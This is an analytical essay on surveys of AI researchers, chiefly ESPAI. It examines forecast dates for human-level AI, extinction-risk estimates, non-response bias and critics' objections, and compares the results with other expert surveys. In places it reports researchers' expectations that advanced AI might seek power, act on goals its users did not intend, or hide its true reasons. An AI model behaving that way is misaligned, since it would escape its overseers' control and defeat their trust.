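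The answers about retail salespeople show the effect more clearly. Among respondents who answered in years, about 85% gave the job at least a 50% chance of being fully automatable within 20 years. Among those who answered with probabilities, only about half did. The sample had been split in half at random, yet a forecast that was unusually cautious in the first group was ordinary in the second.

Grace and colleagues see this effect of wording as evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate. If a change in wording that shouldn't matter can double the expected wait, even the average of many answers to one wording is a poor guide to the truth. Adamczewski adds that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" and would hesitate to call it divided.

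The trend between editions is more reliable, because each edition used both forms. In 2023, even the form that produces later dates gave a shorter wait (34 years) than the two forms combined had given in 2022 (37 years). Researchers' answers can be good evidence that they changed their minds even if they are a weak guide to when HLMI will arrive.

### Why jobs come so much later than tasks

In every edition, the forecast date for FAOL has been more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI. In 2023 the gap was 69 years, four times the effect of asking for probabilities. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, because it has appeared in three separate samples with random assignment.

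The gap also doesn't come from how the organisers combine the answers, because it appears in the medians too. The median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. A few respondents gave huge numbers for FAOL, which may have pushed the average out to 2116, but how extreme those numbers are doesn't affect the median. Among the people who answered with probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

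The most likely causes involve how people understood the questions. Grace and colleagues suggest several, and other answers in the survey support some more than others.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who expected a war or a ban on AI could reasonably have given later dates for FAOL, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. The combined forecasts give FAOL a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI, without disruption, a little over 50%. If the two are the same event, the chance of avoiding disruption can't be more than about 40%, since 40% of 50% is 20%. Researchers would then have to think that a major disruption of science by the middle of the century is more likely than not. Some may think so, but it is hard to believe that the group as a whole does.

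When the organisers asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, many AI researchers chose jobs close to their own. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56, management 49, and arts, entertainment and sports 39. Their dates for specific tasks agree with this, since they expected machines to wire a house before they could write a good machine learning paper or prove a publishable theorem. These answers fit badly with the idea that people picture physical work only when they think about occupations, though that idea is plausible because robots have lagged behind chatbots.

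A third suggestion is that respondents ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and instead estimated when employers would replace everyone. Those dates would be later because hospitals and courts take decades to change. The survey has no question that could check this. The HLMI question gave the same instruction, though, so respondents would have had to ignore it mainly when thinking about jobs.

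The remaining possible explanation is the earlier questions about particular jobs. People in the FAOL group already had a difficult job in mind when they were asked about all occupations, and FAOL can't arrive until the most difficult job can be automated. People in the HLMI group went straight to "every task" and may have pictured typical tasks. Thinking about jobs doesn't seem to produce very late dates by itself. Among people who answered with probabilities, the median chance that retail sales would be fully automatable within 20 years was 50%, compared with 30% for HLMI. Retail sales is an easy case, but the comparison suggests that the word "every", combined with a hard example, pushes forecast dates back more than the word "occupation" does.

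If this is right, the FAOL group may have thought more carefully, and the HLMI date may be too early. People who have looked for the obstacles to a plan often give better estimates than people who haven't. Alternatively, the FAOL group may have focused too much on the hard example and based their date for all occupations on one that is hard to automate.

A third estimate from the same survey is much closer to the forecast for HLMI than to the one for FAOL. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. For example, an area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would have 20 years to go. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

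The projection has its own weaknesses. The median respondent had spent only five years in their area, which is a short period to extrapolate from, and the slowest area of AI would take longer than the median one to reach human level. But the calculation also assumes a constant speed, while 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been faster in the first. Accounting for this acceleration would bring the date even closer. FAOL's date also differs from other forecasts based on people's judgement, which Grace and colleagues found to be much nearer to the HLMI date.

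So the evidence within the survey suggests that FAOL is the outlier and that the order of the questions is a large part of the reason. A future edition could easily test this by asking some respondents about FAOL before they have thought about surgeons or tried to name the last job machines will learn to do.

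## Do the same researchers expect both great benefit and catastrophe?

Most researchers surveyed give some chance to both. In 2023, 64% of ESPAI respondents gave a nonzero probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome from HLMI.

That figure comes from the one question the survey asked every respondent, which was about the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. The five outcomes ranged from extremely good ("e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing") to extremely bad ("e.g. human extinction").

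Five numbers bring out differences that a choice between optimism and pessimism would hide. Here are two invented answers:

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% | 40% |
| On balance good | 60% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 5% |
| Extremely bad | 0% | 10% |

Both researchers assign a 65% probability to good outcomes and 15% to bad ones, so they would give the same answer if asked only whether AI will do more good than harm. But A expects a useful technology with some drawbacks, while B thinks HLMI could transform human life or end it. B wouldn't fit into any of the usual camps, because B shares both the hopes of enthusiasts and the fears of people who are alarmed about AI.

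### How hope and fear overlap

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. AI Impacts concluded in its summary that there are "few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI".

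Across the whole sample, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%. Combining this with the figures for net optimists shows roughly how all the respondents divide:

| | At least 5% on extremely bad outcomes | Less than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Thought good outcomes likelier than bad | 33% | 35% |
| Thought bad outcomes likelier, or both equally likely | 25% | 7% |

More than half of the respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance were therefore optimists overall. Optimists were still less likely to give these outcomes that much chance. 48% of them did so, compared with nearly four in five of the other respondents.

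AI Impacts' conclusion holds up better for pessimists than for optimists. Even if everyone outside the 68% was a net pessimist, pessimists who gave less than 5% to extremely good outcomes would make up only about 13% of the sample. Optimists who gave less than 5% to extremely bad outcomes make up 35%. Some of these optimists may be like researcher A, who expects only modest benefits. Others may have written 2% or 3%, which is still a high probability for something like extinction. But a third of the sample is too many people to call "few" without knowing how they divided the rest of their 100%.

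*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median respondent to the first edition of the survey, in 2016, gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one. The median for an extremely good outcome fell to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome remained at 5% in both years.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier. If expecting faster progress went with expecting more risk, the risk estimates should probably have risen. The change doesn't support such a link, though group averages can't show whether the individuals with the earliest dates are also the most worried.

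AI Impacts' short summary of the 2024 edition gives no percentages for these outcomes, so it doesn't show whether average fear kept falling.

### Three questions about extinction

Each respondent also got one of three questions that asked for a single probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause this at any time, and a quarter estimated the chance that they would cause it "within the next 100 years". The remaining quarter estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it.

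The table compares their answers in 2023 with those for the "extremely bad" outcome in the five-part question.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

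The means are well above the medians because some people gave very high probabilities. The difference between a median of 5% and one of 10% matters less than it seems. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that almost nobody answers with a number such as 7%, so the median is 5% if 47% of respondents give 10% or more, but 10% if 51% do. By this reading the true middle is nearer 8%, and a fair report would give a median of 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and a mean of 9% to 19%.

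Adding the 100-year limit lowers the answers, as it should. Asking about control raises them, which is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. thezvi wonders whether this is the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of judging a detailed story to be more probable than the broader event that includes it. Mentioning loss of control may also have biased people or made them think seriously about the danger. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, and chance could explain a difference of four percentage points. But the question about control also had the higher median in 2022.

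The five-part question is harder to reconcile with the others. On average, respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes 9%, but those asked the general extinction question gave extinction 16%. Extremely bad outcomes should include extinction and anything comparable, so their probability should be at least as high. The five-part question also told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, which should raise the probability if anything. Perhaps people give each outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five. Some may also have counted a future in which humans survive without power as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad". Whatever the reason, many respondents probably don't have one fixed number in mind.

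### What a small probability may mean

One researcher might give extinction 10% after weighing the arguments, and another because they have no idea and don't want to rule anything out. The five-part question makes guesses like this easy, since giving an outcome zero means calling it impossible. Someone who had never thought about HLMI, and had little hope or fear about it, could divide the 100% as 10, 30, 30, 20 and 10, from the best outcome to the worst. They would then count as a net optimist who takes extinction seriously, and as evidence that hope and fear go together.

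Many respondents had thought little about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3% said they had given them a great deal of thought. Among those who had thought about these impacts only "a little" or "very little", AI Impacts found a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as for all respondents. This could mean that people write 5% when they haven't considered a question.

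Some evidence also suggests that the numbers aren't only guesses. Respondents who had given these impacts "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, so more thought doesn't seem to remove the worry. AI Impacts doubts that people who write 5% mean a tiny fraction of a percent, since they could more naturally write 0% or 1%.

The median respondent in 2016 gave a neutral outcome a 20% chance, which raises a similar doubt. thezvi thinks this makes no sense, because machines that do everything better than people could bring a wonderful future or a terrible one but would hardly leave things much as they are. Respondents weren't asked to explain their answers, but they might have meant that large benefits and large harms would roughly cancel out, which is at least coherent.

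Most AI researchers seem not to be certain of either a good or a bad future. It is much less clear whether most of them have a worked-out view that combines both possibilities.

### Concern about nearer dangers

The camps also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. The skeptics Bender and Hanna object that speculation about AI destroying humanity distracts from the people AI already harms. If researchers were divided the same way, those who fear catastrophe would care less about ordinary problems, and vice versa.

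Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the respondents in 2023 how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The possible answers were none, a little, substantial and extreme. These five scenarios had the largest shares answering "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
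| AI manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting some people disproportionately | 71% |

The other scenarios included discrimination by biased systems, people spending less time together, and a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. Of the respondents, 47% were substantially or extremely concerned that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless. For each scenario, more than 30% were substantially or extremely concerned.

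thezvi finds this ranking hard to square with the answers about extinction. Anyone who sees a 10% chance of human extinction ought to be extremely concerned about it, and deepfakes shouldn't top the list. One explanation thezvi offers is that respondents had two kinds of AI in mind. When asked what was concerning, they thought of systems like those they already knew, and when asked about HLMI, they thought of something far more powerful. They may also have named the concerns that seemed socially expected.

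But the ratings don't compare the scenarios in the way this criticism assumes. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the ratings don't show which reason a researcher had. A researcher could be extremely concerned about false information because it is already spreading, and still think a small chance of extinction matters more. The ratings also cover only thirty years, while the question about HLMI covers the long run.

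The results show that people who worry about present harms often fear catastrophe too. Grace and colleagues chose at random who would rate the scenarios, so the raters' answers should be close to those of the whole sample. If 86% have substantial or extreme concern about false information and 58% give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, then at least 44% must do both.

Even so, many researchers think people's concerns about future AI risks come largely from misunderstanding AI research. Asked how far this was true, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely", while 17% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". These answers don't have to contradict the ones about extinction, since a researcher can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and also that most people fear it for the wrong reasons. They may help explain why researchers can sound dismissive in public while giving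 disaster a substantial probability in a survey.

### Safety research and the pace of progress

Respondents agreed more about safety research than about the future. In 2023, 70% thought society should prioritize safety research more than it did, up from 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. About a third wanted "much more" priority, over twice the share in 2016.

The survey defines safety research broadly, as any AI research whose main aim is to reduce risks rather than to improve what AI can do. Half of the respondents in 2023 saw an extra example about biased systems, which made no difference to the results. People who worry mainly about discrimination and people who worry mainly about losing control of AI could both ask for more safety research, so the answers don't measure concern about extinction specifically.

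The survey also asked about a safety problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has described: with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For instance, a system told to prevent traffic deaths might do so by stopping all traffic. In 2023, 41% of respondents called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now. thezvi was surprised that so few put it among the most important problems, and noted that this share had been 21% the year before.

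Respondents had reasons to expect this kind of trouble. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some of the most advanced AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent gave ten of them at least an even chance. The exception was taking actions to gain power, which is central to many arguments that AI could cause extinction. In addition, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of a typical leading system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices.

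Respondents disagreed, however, about how fast AI should progress. The survey asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
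| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more people preferred faster progress (39%) than slower (35%), and over half chose the current speed or a little slower. Many of those who saw a real chance of catastrophe must therefore not have wanted a slowdown. thezvi suggests that this is reasonable for anyone who thinks HLMI is decades away, because slowing down in the 2020s would then delay medicines and other benefits while doing little about a distant danger. The survey's published results don't show whether the people who wanted slower progress were the ones who expected HLMI soonest.

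Researchers gave these answers in October 2023, and opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That survey used a different question and different respondents, so the difference from 35% doesn't by itself show that opinion changed.

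## Do the survey's respondents speak for the field?

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes from HLMI at least a 5% chance. Although 85% of the researchers with working addresses never answered, headlines presented results like this as what researchers think. If the nonrespondents' views differ from the respondents', the results have non-response bias.

### What a 15% response rate allows

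The response rate alone rules out very little. Suppose a share *r* of the people invited answered, and a share *p* of those gave at least a 5% chance. The share of everyone invited who would give at least a 5% chance is *rp* if none of the nonrespondents would, and *rp* + (1 − *r*) if all of them would. With *r* = 0.15 and *p* = 0.58, that share could be anywhere from about 9% to about 94%.

Even the lower limit represents nearly 1,600 published AI researchers, which is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. But to say anything about most researchers, we need evidence about the people who declined.

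Grace (2024) summarised the results in an online forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. A commenter called lilly argued that the low response rate made the results weak evidence, noting that the medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60% and the BMJ above 65%. The commenter suggested inviting about 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that paying $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate the year before.

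Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Their 15% is respectable by that standard, but a survey with a typical response rate can still have a large bias.

Paul Christiano, one of the alarmed experts, gave lilly a more useful reply by asking how strong the bias would have to be. If worried researchers were *k* times as likely to answer as the rest, the true odds that a researcher is worried would be the odds among respondents divided by *k*. The table applies this to two survey results. In each column, "worried" means giving extremely bad outcomes at least the probability shown.

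| How likely the worried were to answer, compared with the rest | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 67% | 48% |
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 48% | 29% |
| Twice as likely | 41% | 23% |
| Three times as likely | 32% | 17% |

Christiano found it hard to believe that worried researchers were even twice as likely to answer, because the invitation described the survey as being about AI progress. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most, and he expected opinion to have no larger an effect. If he is right, the survey's broad picture holds, but "most researchers give at least 5%" may not, because the share would fall below half if worried researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to answer. "A large minority" is a safer description, since it would hold even if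 they were three times as likely.

### Skipped questions and early exits

Some critics suspected that unconcerned people had skipped the questions about extinction or closed the survey when they reached them. Grace rebuts this for the 2023 survey in the AI Impacts FAQ. Respondents had to answer the five-part question about HLMI to continue, and 95% of them finished the survey. For the separate extinction questions, Grace considers a worst case in which the least concerned 5% left early and the least concerned 5% of those remaining skipped the question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

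The reply is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished the survey. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell between the two editions, and part of that fall could therefore reflect differences in who finished.

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have put the risk of extinction below 5%, including them would lower the share who put it at 5% or more from 58% to 49%. That assumption is surely too extreme, because many of them probably left before seeing any mention of extinction. It first came up on the third page, and people could view only three pages before they had to answer something.

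### Who answered and who didn't

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They then checked whether groups with lower response rates held different opinions.

| Group | How often they took part | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median for extinction as academics, 5% |
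| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, against 58% overall |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to answer as the average person invited | Earlier dates for HLMI and a median of 10% for extinction |

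(The opinions in the last row come from people who took their first degree in Asia. The medians for North America and Europe were both 5%.)

Correcting for these differences would change little. People who had studied in Asia made up about 39% of those who forecast HLMI and gave a region, and would have made up about 46% if they had responded at the average rate. Since they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, the correction would make the combined date roughly a year earlier and raise the estimates of risk slightly. Women were only about one in ten of the people invited, so even if their opinions differed from men's by 20 points, the correction would shift the overall result by less than one point.

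Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't generally answer requests for more work from strangers. She told Scientific American that surveys like this probably attract junior people who get less email. Highly cited researchers did answer less often, which partly supports her, but they were no less worried than others. People with at least twenty years in their field were less worried, with 48% giving extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, so a shortage of these veterans could have raised the overall figure a little.

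Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts didn't recruit from the main conferences on AI and ethics. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, because AI Impacts didn't invite researchers who publish only at those conferences. The survey can represent, at most, researchers who publish at the six venues it recruited from.

The larger problem is that these comparisons only detect bias linked to traits the organisers could look up. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as unconcerned ones of the same sex, region and seniority, the table above could look exactly the same.

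One way to address this problem is to follow up with people who didn't respond. Müller and Bostrom did so after their 2012–2013 survey, partly because a conference speaker had refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". They personally emailed 28 non-respondents and got three answers. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group. This gave no sign that doubters had been less likely to respond, but three answers are too few to rule it out.

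Grace had a similar problem in 2024 with the link that let people say why they were declining. Twelve people used it. Two of them mentioned, among other reasons, wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as distant risks drawing attention from "systemic problems". A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that about 10% of non-respondents might decline because of their opinions, though she thinks that unlikely. If it were true, and all of those people would have given less than 5%, the 58% would fall only to about 53%, but the 10% is close to a guess.

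### Were worried researchers more likely to take part?

The 2016 survey had been widely discussed, so a researcher who recognised the organisers' names on the invitation might have expected questions about risk.

Grace doubts that recognition of her or AI Impacts mattered much. In 2016 almost nobody had heard of AI Impacts, yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was already 5%. In 2024 only four respondents mentioned Grace by name in their written comments. She also argues that recognition should be more common in some groups, such as people who studied in the United States, but every group she checked had a median of at least 5% for extinction.

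The comparison with 2016 is the best of these arguments. Grace's 2022 trial of different logos and affiliations is weaker evidence, because she also changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and doesn't regard the trial as a careful experiment.

Grace accepts that people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe were probably more likely to answer. Some wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had received the invitation. But not many respondents can have worked on AI safety, since almost anyone who does would be among the 10.3% who had thought most about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if everyone in that 10.3% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the other respondents must have done so too.

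*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts, with an estimated response rate of 10%. It addressed the same worry more directly, by separating participants who worked in AI safety from those in academia and industry. AI Impacts could do the same by asking respondents whether they work on safety.

Grace's main evidence is that people who had barely thought about these impacts gave the same 5% median as everyone else. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because of their interest in the subject, which is a good reason to doubt that committed alarmists produced the 5%. But people who have thought hard about AI catastrophe and rejected the idea could still be missing from the survey.

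Critics have also pointed to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 research. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence.

Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. She adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 paying respondents in order to reduce bias, then introduce bias to please the people who provided the money. The organisers also registered their analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data, which Adamczewski used for the reanalysis. So there is little reason to suspect that anyone distorted the results.

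The funding could still have influenced what the survey is about, even if everyone involved was honest, because funders who fear extinction tend to support researchers who already want to ask about it.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that, under that assumption, almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He thought the survey focused on how much people should worry, whereas policymakers need a careful analysis of the risks.

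Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that respondents were invited to speculate about extinction with no explanation of how AI would cause it.

Grace answers that AI researchers' beliefs about this danger are worth at least one survey. That justifies asking about the danger, but it doesn't show that the questions were neutral. The best evidence on neutrality comes from randomly assigning different wordings to respondents.

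The assumption that HLMI will exist doesn't seem to have inflated the numbers. The five-part question included that assumption but produced a lower average than the general question about extinction, which did not include it. The five-part question also gave equal room to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

Dietterich's point about the assumption matters more for how people report the answers. A researcher might give HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing and, if it does exist, a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Leaving aside other kinds of AI, the researcher's overall estimate would be 5%, but a headline that left out the condition would report 10%.

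Grace takes the similar medians for the three extinction questions as a sign that the result is robust. But all three used the phrase "human extinction", so comparing them can't show the phrase's effect. A better test would be to ask some respondents to describe the worst outcome they consider realistic and estimate its probability, without mentioning extinction first. This would also help with van Erven's complaint, because respondents would have to say what they thought might happen.

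Dietterich stayed out of the survey because of his views, so his refusal is also evidence about non-response. If many researchers did the same, the survey undercounts the skeptics who have thought most about the subject, and neither the demographic comparison nor the answers of people who had barely thought about it would reveal this. There is some evidence against a large effect. Respondents who had thought a lot about these impacts gave a median 9% chance of extinction, so the missing skeptics would have to be numerous, and unusually reluctant to answer, to reverse the pattern.

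This possibility matters more for the question of whether researchers divide into camps than for the 5% median. The finding that most researchers see some chance of both wonderful and terrible outcomes comes from people willing to put numbers on both. Someone who thinks the exercise is nonsense is likely to quit the survey, so the field may be somewhat more divided than the respondents are.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

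Even a representative sample wouldn't help if respondents gave numbers that didn't reflect their beliefs. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other group's. A similar shift would turn an estimate of 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

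Grace doubts that AI researchers would shift this much. Many of them gave 10% or more, and it is hard to see what those answers would mean if 5% meant something minuscule. She knows of only one study that found the effect, and AI researchers have more mathematical training than most college graduates. People who have thought about the question at length also tend to give higher numbers, when they should give lower ones if seeing it in perspective made the risk look negligible.

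These are good reasons to reject the idea that people who answer 5% really mean "one in a million". They are weaker against a milder suggestion from Joshua Blake, another commenter on the forum, who suspects that many people put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". Blake treats 5% to 10% as an upper limit on what the median AI researcher really believes. The next survey could test his suggestion by asking a random half of respondents to answer in the form "1 in X".

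It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to extinction, because the questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. Grace lists this as one of the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents wrote about dangers other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. A reporter who shortens the result to "a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" may therefore overstate how likely many respondents think extinction is.

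### Does building AI help people forecast it?

Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, the results could mislead us about AI, because the researchers themselves could be wrong. People who expect little from a technology seldom make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the forecast dates too early. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard talk, says that researchers' choice of career may also lead them to underestimate the risk, although their knowledge of the technical difficulties could have the opposite effect.

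Research on expert judgement gives further reason for caution. Grace and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's book on political experts and a 2021 paper by Savage and colleagues on technology forecasts as evidence that specialists often forecast poorly. AI researchers know what current systems can do and which methods are improving. Predicting when machines could do every job, or whether they will cause a catastrophe, also requires judgements about investment, regulation and war, which researchers don't learn to make by publishing at NeurIPS.

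Researchers' dates for HLMI are also so far apart that many of them must be badly wrong. The average could still be accurate if their mistakes are in different directions and cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake they share, even in a larger sample, and the effect of asking for probabilities instead of years looks like a shared mistake.

Grace argues that governments already rely on guesses about AI whenever they decide whether to regulate it or speed it up, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and she thinks the right response to them is often urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problems they point to. Dietterich wanted something similar when he refused to fill in the survey.

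## Do other surveys of experts find the same views?

Thomas Dietterich, who refused to fill in the ESPAI survey, helped write a study of the field for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) that included a survey of the AAAI community. University College London (UCL), the Pew Research Center and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, have also surveyed experts since 2024. None of these organisations shares AI Impacts' focus on existential risk, so their surveys help show whether ESPAI's results depend on who ran it.

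On several points they agree with ESPAI. Some of their most quoted results seem to contradict it, but mostly because they answer different questions.

### Who took part

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the UCL survey, the largest of the four. The researchers collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv since 2020 and emailed a random sample of 99,516. This group is broader than ESPAI's because it includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% finished, and the analysis covers 4.3%.

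Pew Research Center emailed invitations for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* to 7,933 people in the United States who had presented or published at one of 21 conferences. These included NeurIPS, business events such as the AI Summit New York, and two conferences on ethics and fairness. This mix partly answers Margaret Mitchell's objection to ESPAI's choice of conferences. The first invitations got very few responses, so Pew rewrote them, waited for the academic year to start, and offered a $25 gift card after a trial with 400 people.

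Pew asked 5,410 US adults from its standing panel similar questions. Of the panel members it contacted, 91% answered, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting people who had declined to join the panel or had left it. A low response rate is less of a problem here than in a survey of experts, because Pew can weight the answers to match the known makeup of the US population. Nobody has such figures for AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the people who responded.

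AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students and two-thirds from universities. They could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with physical bodies. The percentages for a topic may therefore describe only the people drawn to it.

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, describes a survey that CFR emailed to its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes. Only 17% of respondents who gave their profession worked in AI or computer science research, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. The survey covers foreign policy experts, so it can't confirm or contradict what AI researchers think.

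| Survey | Respondents | Dates | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL | 4,260 authors of AI papers, worldwide | June–July 2024 | 7.6% started, 4.3% analysed |
| Pew | 1,013 AI experts in the US | August–October 2024 | about 13% |
| AAAI | 475 members of the AI research community | report of March 2025 | not given |
| CFR | 362 mostly foreign policy experts | April–June 2026 | not given |

### More good than harm

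In the UCL survey, 54% of researchers said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal, and 9% said the risks are greater, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of Pew's experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. eWeek adds that 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited. In ESPAI, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, so optimists outnumber pessimists by at least two to one in all three samples.

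O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, the 87% who think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. That includes the third who called them equal, an answer that doesn't show much optimism because someone could give it while expecting enormous risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey by Bao and colleagues that gives better evidence on whether the same people are both hopeful and fearful about AI. Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists into groups by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both as high. Another 29% were classed as ambiguous, 21% as positive, and just under 10% as skeptical. A method like this always produces groups, so it can't show that real boundaries separate them. But if the field were split between enthusiasts and skeptics, most of the scientists would have been in the positive and skeptical groups, and only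 30% were. The result fits ESPAI's finding that most respondents give some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The public is much less hopeful. In Pew's survey, 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, and 51% were more concerned than excited. In Britain, 36% of people surveyed in 2023 didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, while fewer than 1% of the researchers in UCL's survey said the same. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that this comparison is imprecise, because their respondents came from 92 countries.

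The two groups differ mostly about AI's benefits and agree more about its harms. Researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that similar shares of experts and the public in the United States want more control and regulation of AI, and that both doubt its role in news and elections.

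### Which dangers come first

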